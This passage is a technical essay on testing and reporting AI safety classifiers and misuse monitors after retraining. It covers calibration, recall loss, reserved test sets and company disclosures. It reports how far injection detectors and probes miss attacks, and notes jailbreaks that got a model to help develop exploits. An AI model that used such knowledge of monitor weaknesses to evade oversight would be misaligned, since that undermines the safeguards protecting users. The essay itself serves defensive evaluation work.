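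With only 200 Dolly prompts for calibration, chance could explain a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but not a higher one. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 reference prompts, 300 of them also from Dolly. The calibration prompts were not among those 300, but they still scored lower than real users' prompts. A developer who calibrates a retrained model on new examples from a source already used in training may have the same problem.

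Biswas instead froze the thresholds of three injection detectors (the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and one from ProtectAI) and changed both the attacks and the harmless inputs. Each threshold gave 1% false positives on 399 harmless prompts. On other data, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. The ProtectAI detector's false positive rate reached 46% on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The thresholds weren't good even on the data set used for calibration, where the detectors missed 53% to 84% of attacks.

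Biswas also tried a general language model as a judge. Its AUROC was 0.909 on instructions that hijack an assistant's behaviour from inside a document, but it missed 80.5% of them at the frozen threshold. The threshold was too strict for these documents, since only 0.1% of the harmless ones were flagged. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, but an AUROC of 0.909 doesn't show that a threshold with 1% false positives would catch most of the attacks. No new threshold could have solved the problem for the ProtectAI detector, which had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same task.

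With thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, the three detectors could miss an attack only if they gave it a probability above 97% of being harmless. This largely explains why the attacks they missed had an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless, which Biswas interprets as dangerous overconfidence.

### Recall at the new threshold

Resetting the threshold can bring the false-positive rate back down but greatly reduce recall. Before recalibration, MTK's average recall over twelve attack families on the language model Llama 2 was 96.5%, but it flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated it on real users' prompts, its false-positive rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, and its average recall on Llama 2 fell to 57.0%.

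The loss was very uneven. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of the SAA family of attacks, although its AUROC for that family was 0.918. On Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. When many attacks in a family have nearly the same score, a very small change in the threshold can decide whether the classifier catches almost all of them or almost none.

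Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the detector itself, which is closer to what happens in a refit. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style attacks, refitted the detector and recalibrated the threshold. On Llama 3, recall on other SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the remaining eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, another language model, recall on those eleven families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and recall on SAA also fell. A refit normally adds attacks without removing others, so it may reduce recall less. A developer who checked only the false-positive rate would not have noticed these changes in recall.

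*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a method for adjusting the threshold automatically when inputs change. For each input, the method lists the labels ("harmless", "unsafe" or both) that the classifier can't rule out, and the list should include the correct label 90% of the time. Leong kept four classifiers fixed, calibrated them on 300 harmless examples and tested them on attacks. The share of inputs with the correct label on the list (coverage) started between 88% and 91.5% but fell to between 17.5% and 39.5% on paraphrased attacks.

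The adjustment gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, it did almost nothing, because the old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart that every calibration example got the same minimum weight. For the fourth, it raised coverage on paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers raised coverage on a collection of public jailbreaks for two of the others, from 55.5% to 88.5% and from 69.0% to 89.5%.

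These gains are hard to interpret. The calibration examples were all harmless and the later ones were all attacks, so reweighting could not show how attacks score. A list containing both labels also always counts as correct, and Leong did not measure how often the classifiers produced one. They may have reached higher coverage just by leaving more inputs undecided.

Harmless traffic was easier to handle. Leong built a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's recent scores changes. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on representative traffic. But Leong had first removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. A developer measuring a retrained model's false-positive rate has to keep such prompts in the sample,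 because harmless prompts scored as unsafe are the classifier's false positives.

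## Ways to test and report a classifier retrained on all data

A developer can train a safety classifier on almost every known attack and still have a test result for that classifier. Five designs are worth considering, and some work well together. The designs differ in how many attacks they leave out of training, how soon they produce a score and what the developer can claim afterwards.

### Deploying the model that took the test

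The simplest option is to skip the refit, so that the published score describes the deployed classifier. The developer can estimate how much the extra data would have helped with the earlier formula, Err(*n*) = *a* + *b*/*n*. Suppose the evaluated model in the invented example misses 2.0% of its test attacks, and another model, trained on 60% of the data instead of 80%, misses 2.2%. Then *b* is 0.48 and *a* is 1.4, so a refit on all the data should miss about 1.88%. Without the refit, the classifier would miss roughly one more attack per 1,000, which is a smaller difference than a new random seed might make.

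Skipping the refit does this little harm only because the split was random. If the test set holds the only examples of some attack family, skipping the refit means deploying a classifier that was never trained on that family, and a clean test does not justify that gap.

### Refitting and reporting the old score

A developer can also retrain the classifier on all the data, run no further tests and publish the earlier score as an estimate for the training procedure. This leaves no attacks out of training and requires no work beyond the retraining. The developer could accurately write that a model trained in the same way on four-fifths of the data caught 98% of further prompts from the same families.

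The statement is more useful if the developer also reports how much recall varied across several seeds and splits. That may be enough for a spam filter, but relying on it alone is hard to defend for a classifier that guards against help with weapons, since a hundred attacks kept out of the retraining would be enough to reveal a refit that went badly wrong.

### Holding back a few prompts from every family

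A reserved set contains data that the developer never trains on, not even for the refit. Leaving a whole family of known attacks out of training looks reckless, but leaving out individual prompts looks much less so. If the developer in the invented example reserves ten prompts from each of the 40 families, the refit model still trains on 490 of the 500 prompts in each family. When only one example of an attack exists, the developer can train on it and write new variants for the test.

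The result is a recall figure for the deployed classifier, though only on further prompts from known families.

A reserved set becomes development data once its results have led to a change in the classifier. One way to handle this is to move the used prompts into training after each release and reserve new ones for the next.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose the refit model catches all 300 attacks in a reserved set. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after *n* attacks without a miss is about 3/*n*, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 attacks. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

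The same reasoning applies to false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several classifiers on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. One of them, the general language model GLM-5.3 Flash, flagged none. The paper gives 0.12% as the upper end of a 95% interval for the model's false-positive rate. The 3/*n* rule gives a lower figure, 0.09%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

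When recall is further from 100%, the usual standard error is good enough. At 80% recall with 400 independent attacks it is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02,

so the margin is about 4 percentage points either way.

Attacks from one family are not independent, however. A classifier that misses one prompt in a template will probably miss others. If each family contributes *m* attacks and the results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* attacks are worth only

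*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 20 families of 20 attacks and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, the 400 attacks are worth about 60, and the margin grows to 10 points. A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. At an average recall of 80%, it means that recall varies between families with a standard deviation of about 22 points, and Fomin found 21 points across six datasets.

| Test set | Attacks | Worth about | Margin at 80% recall |
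|---|---|---|---|
| 400 families of 1 | 400 | 400 | 3.9 points |
| 200 families of 2 | 400 | 308 | 4.5 points |
| 20 families of 20 | 400 | 60 | 10.1 points |
| 20 families of 200 | 4,000 | 66 | 9.7 points |
| 100 families of 20 | 2,000 | 299 | 4.5 points |

Ten times as many prompts from the same 20 families would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 67 independent attacks (20/0.3). Four whole families from the invented example would contain 2,000 attacks but be equivalent to about 13 independent ones, with a margin of error of more than 20 points, which is another reason not to reserve whole families. Leave-one-family-out testing uses all 40 families and has a margin of error of about seven points, but it measures the training procedure rather than the deployed classifier.

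Baygin and colleagues count more strictly. For a claim about new people, they treat 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people as 30 independent units. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula would give 90. It gives 30 only if all the recordings from each person produce the same result. Their rule is a safe choice when nobody has measured the correlation.

The penalty depends on the claim. If the developer only wants to know about further prompts from the same 40 families, differences between families add no uncertainty, because the test includes all of them. The 400 reserved prompts, ten from each family, then count as about 400 independent prompts, provided that the developer picked them at random within each family.

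### Testing each batch before training on it

New attacks keep arriving, and the developer can use every batch twice, for a test first and for training afterwards.

1. Freeze the deployed classifier and its threshold, and note the date.
2. Collect attacks first seen after that date, from sources that don't depend on whether the classifier flagged them.
3. Mark each attack as a variant of a known family or a member of a new one.
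4. Run the frozen classifier on the batch, and record its recall on each of the two groups and the number of families in each.
5. Add the batch to the training data, refit, and set a new threshold on recent harmless traffic.
6. Deploy the refit model and go back to step 1.

Attacks stay out of training only while the test runs. Every score measures how a classifier that was in use at the time handled attacks that appeared after its training. However, the newest retrained model has no such score on the day of its release.

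The developer can forecast one from the earlier rounds. Suppose six successive versions had recall of 84%, 79%, 88%, 81%, 76% and 84% on the batches that followed them. The mean is 82% and the standard deviation is 4.2 points, so a rough 95% range for the next version is

82 ± 2.57 × 4.2 × √(1 + 1/6),

or 70% to 94%. The range is wide partly because it includes differences between one refit and the next, as well as changes in the attacks. A single held-out test has neither in its interval. People who trust the procedure get six runs of it here, people who want the deployed model tested get a score for each past version, and those who want fresh attacks get those too. I.e. all three camps could accept the record, even if they would still disagree about the version released this morning.

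Step 2 is the hard part. If the developer collects only attacks that got past the frozen classifier, its recall on them will be zero, and if the developer collects only attacks the classifier flagged, recall will be 100%. Forum posts, red teams and attacks on other companies' products are better sources. Sangfor's scores on six new threats, measured just before training on them, come close to such a record, but they are probably too low to serve as a forecast because those threats had already got past its product.

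Antivirus testers have long worked this way. In its retrospective tests, the laboratory AV-Comparatives stopped updating the products on a fixed date and ran them on malware that appeared later. Virus Bulletin's "reactive and proactive" tests used malware from the three weeks before the product submission deadline and the week after it, so readers could compare how well products detected recent and entirely new malware. Stopping updates is a little unfair to antivirus products, which normally receive them every day, but it is fairer to a safety classifier that stays in service for weeks. The malware in these tests did not change in response to the product, though, so a developer who copies the method still needs a red team to learn what happens when attackers adapt.

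OpenAI used dates in a similar way to measure what a model can do. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious vulnerabilities made public more recently, between June and August 2026.

### Running the old and new classifiers side by side

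The developer can have the retrained model score live traffic while the old classifier still decides what to block, as Anthropic did for a month with its *Constitutional Classifiers++* production system. Reviewers then need to read only the prompts where the two disagree.

Suppose that, out of a million prompts, both classifiers flag 1,300, the old one alone flags another 150, and the refit model alone flags another 250. Reviewers read the 400 disagreements and find 10 attacks among the 150 and 40 among the 250. The refit model therefore catches 30 more attacks and raises 70 more false alarms. If the reviewers also read the 1,300 and find 450 attacks there, the totals are 490 for the refit model and 460 for the old one, so the refit model's recall on this traffic is about 6.5% higher in relative terms. The actual recall of each model remains unknown, because nobody knows how many attacks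 both missed.

Part of this comparison works even without reviewers. If two classifiers disagree on 400 prompts in a million, their false-positive rates can differ by at most about 0.04 percentage points, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. If the old classifier's rate is well established, that limit may be all the developer needs to know about the new classifier's rate.

The comparison of recall favours the refit model, because live attackers have been adapting to the old classifier, not the new one. Using the refit model's decisions for a small random share of users would remove much of this advantage, at some risk to the product if the refit went badly. Running both classifiers also roughly doubles the computation.

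### Reserved and external tests in 2026

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested a released classifier, a small language model for Russian and English, on a reserved set. Three of the team's four internal test sets had influenced decisions about which changes to keep, and the team hadn't recorded how often it used them. It had set the fourth aside before development. It ran the frozen classifier on that set once and changed nothing afterwards. In the same run, it scored the other three sets again and matched the earlier results to ten decimal places, which is an easy way to confirm that the model under test is the right one.

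The reserved set has 156 Russian dialogues, each with an attack and a reply. The classifier flagged 142 of the attacks, a miss rate of 9.0% (95% interval 5.4% to 14.5%). Its miss rates on two of the development sets were higher, at 11.4% and 20.6%. But the reserved set contains no harmless requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would have caught all 156 attacks.

The classifier had a much bigger problem with the replies. It flagged 40 of the 71 harmless ones, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on the development sets. Oblakov and colleagues suggest that the cause is the replies' style, because the replies continue the role-play from jailbreak attempts. The sets differ too much for the gap to measure how far the team had overfitted its development data, but the team would not have learned of this weakness from the two development sets.

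The development sets had also shaped the training data. An early version missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, partly because the test swapped some letters differently from the training data. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after the team made the letter swaps match and rebalanced the training examples. The repair was sensible, but the 12.5% applies to only one way of swapping letters.

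The same study also reports 99.9% recall on Russian prompt injections, measured on a test set that shares at least 27.1% of its content with the training data. The classifier caught all 22 prompt injections in the reserved set, but with so few examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as 13%.

Oblakov and colleagues gave each reply to the released classifier as if a user had written it, whereas in normal use it would be marked as the assistant's. Their test therefore didn't quite match how the model would be deployed. Besides reserving data carefully, a developer has to copy the input format of the real product.

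In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared small classifiers with large language models as judges of harmful answers. They left two public benchmarks untouched until they had finished choosing models. Their 563,216 training pairs of prompts and answers came from only 9,968 source prompts, so they kept all pairs from the same source prompt on the same side of every split. For the test, they ran the benchmarks' 1,400 prompts through four language models, using four attack techniques and two randomness settings. After removing failures, they had 42,899 test examples.

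That is about 31 examples per prompt. If examples from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the full set is equivalent to perhaps 4,300 independent examples, which is still plenty. The labels are a bigger worry because they describe the prompt, while the classifiers have to judge the answer. When a language model refuses a harmful request, a classifier that correctly passes the refusal may count as having missed an attack, even on an untouched test set.

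Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe to detect cyber misuse in long agent sessions. They kept related conversations in the same split and set the thresholds on validation data so that at most 5% of harmless sessions there would raise an alarm. In the main test, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages and 5.4% of harmless sessions.

They then used the same thresholds on outside data. The probe's recall on short harmful requests was 78.7%. It flagged 0.56% of the harmless coding sessions but 5.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so a published false-positive rate needs a description of the traffic as well as the threshold.

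Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of Shade's attempts had succeeded. With it, 0.56% would have succeeded without raising an alarm, but for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still got past the probe. Alfano and colleagues point out that Shade had never faced the probe and so could not adapt to it. They don't describe refitting the probe on the test sessions afterward, so these scores are for the model they evaluated.

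### What companies disclose about their classifiers

OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each language model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Scores from the previous model's probes are therefore weak evidence about the new ones. OpenAI tested its misuse monitors on difficult cases from production traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. It doesn't say in its account of that test whether it had kept those cases out of the monitors' training data.

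The card discloses more about how OpenAI tested the language model than about how it tested the monitors. Half the prompts in the language model's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training. A similar explanation of the monitors' tests would make their scores far easier to interpret.

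OpenAI also attacked the model with its safeguards switched on. It first repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found no material regressions. This does test the new system, but on known attacks, which may be in the training data. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It put mitigations in place and was still testing them against new and adapted attacks. It doesn't say in that section whether it retrained a classifier on the new jailbreaks. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but readers can't tell whether they tested the system before or after those mitigations.

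Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports evaluations of the model's final snapshots unless otherwise specified, and each section names the configuration tested. Classifiers need their own version labels because Anthropic can replace one without changing the language model. In June, Anthropic reported on internal and external red-teaming of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It added a retrained classifier later that month, so the earlier results no longer exactly described the safeguards users had.

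Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards with both the old and the retrained classifier and found them extremely strong, but it gives no figures from those tests. Its own figure of over 99% is for the technique the classifier was retrained to block, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the test prompts were separate from the training prompts.

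For the biology update in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful content. The announcement gives the 85% drop in diverted queries but no recall figure and no description of the test set. Raising a threshold would also reduce diverted queries, so readers need the recall of both versions on the same unseen attacks to know whether the new version misses more of them. According to the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, the model has the same biological safeguards that Anthropic deployed with Fable 5. Fable 5 had had two biology classifiers by then, so the summary needed a version number to identify which one Fable 5.1 uses.

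Google's study of probes for Gemini, as described earlier, has detailed scores for the research probes and none for the production ones.

### A model statement

A developer could answer most of these questions in three short paragraphs. The sample below continues the invented example, with 400 attacks in reserve. A developer who ran no tests on the deployed classifier should say so in the last paragraph.

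> We trained the deployed classifier, version 2.1, on 19,600 attacks from 40 families and 200,000 harmless prompts. Before that, we used the same procedure on a random four-fifths of these data to train an evaluation model, which we never deployed. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, the evaluation model caught 98% of the remaining attacks, all from families it had trained on. When we left out one family at a time, average recall on the missing family was 80%. We set the threshold for version 2.1 on 100,000 harmless prompts from live traffic, all collected after training. On another 100,000, it flagged 104, or 0.10%. Version 2.1 caught 393 of 400 attacks that we had kept out of training, ten from each known family (98%, 95% interval 96% to 99%). It also caught 316 of 400 attacks from 20 new families, which an outside red team wrote after training (79%, give or take about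 10 points). We have not retrained version 2.1 on the red team's attacks. We will use them to train version 2.2, which will need new tests.
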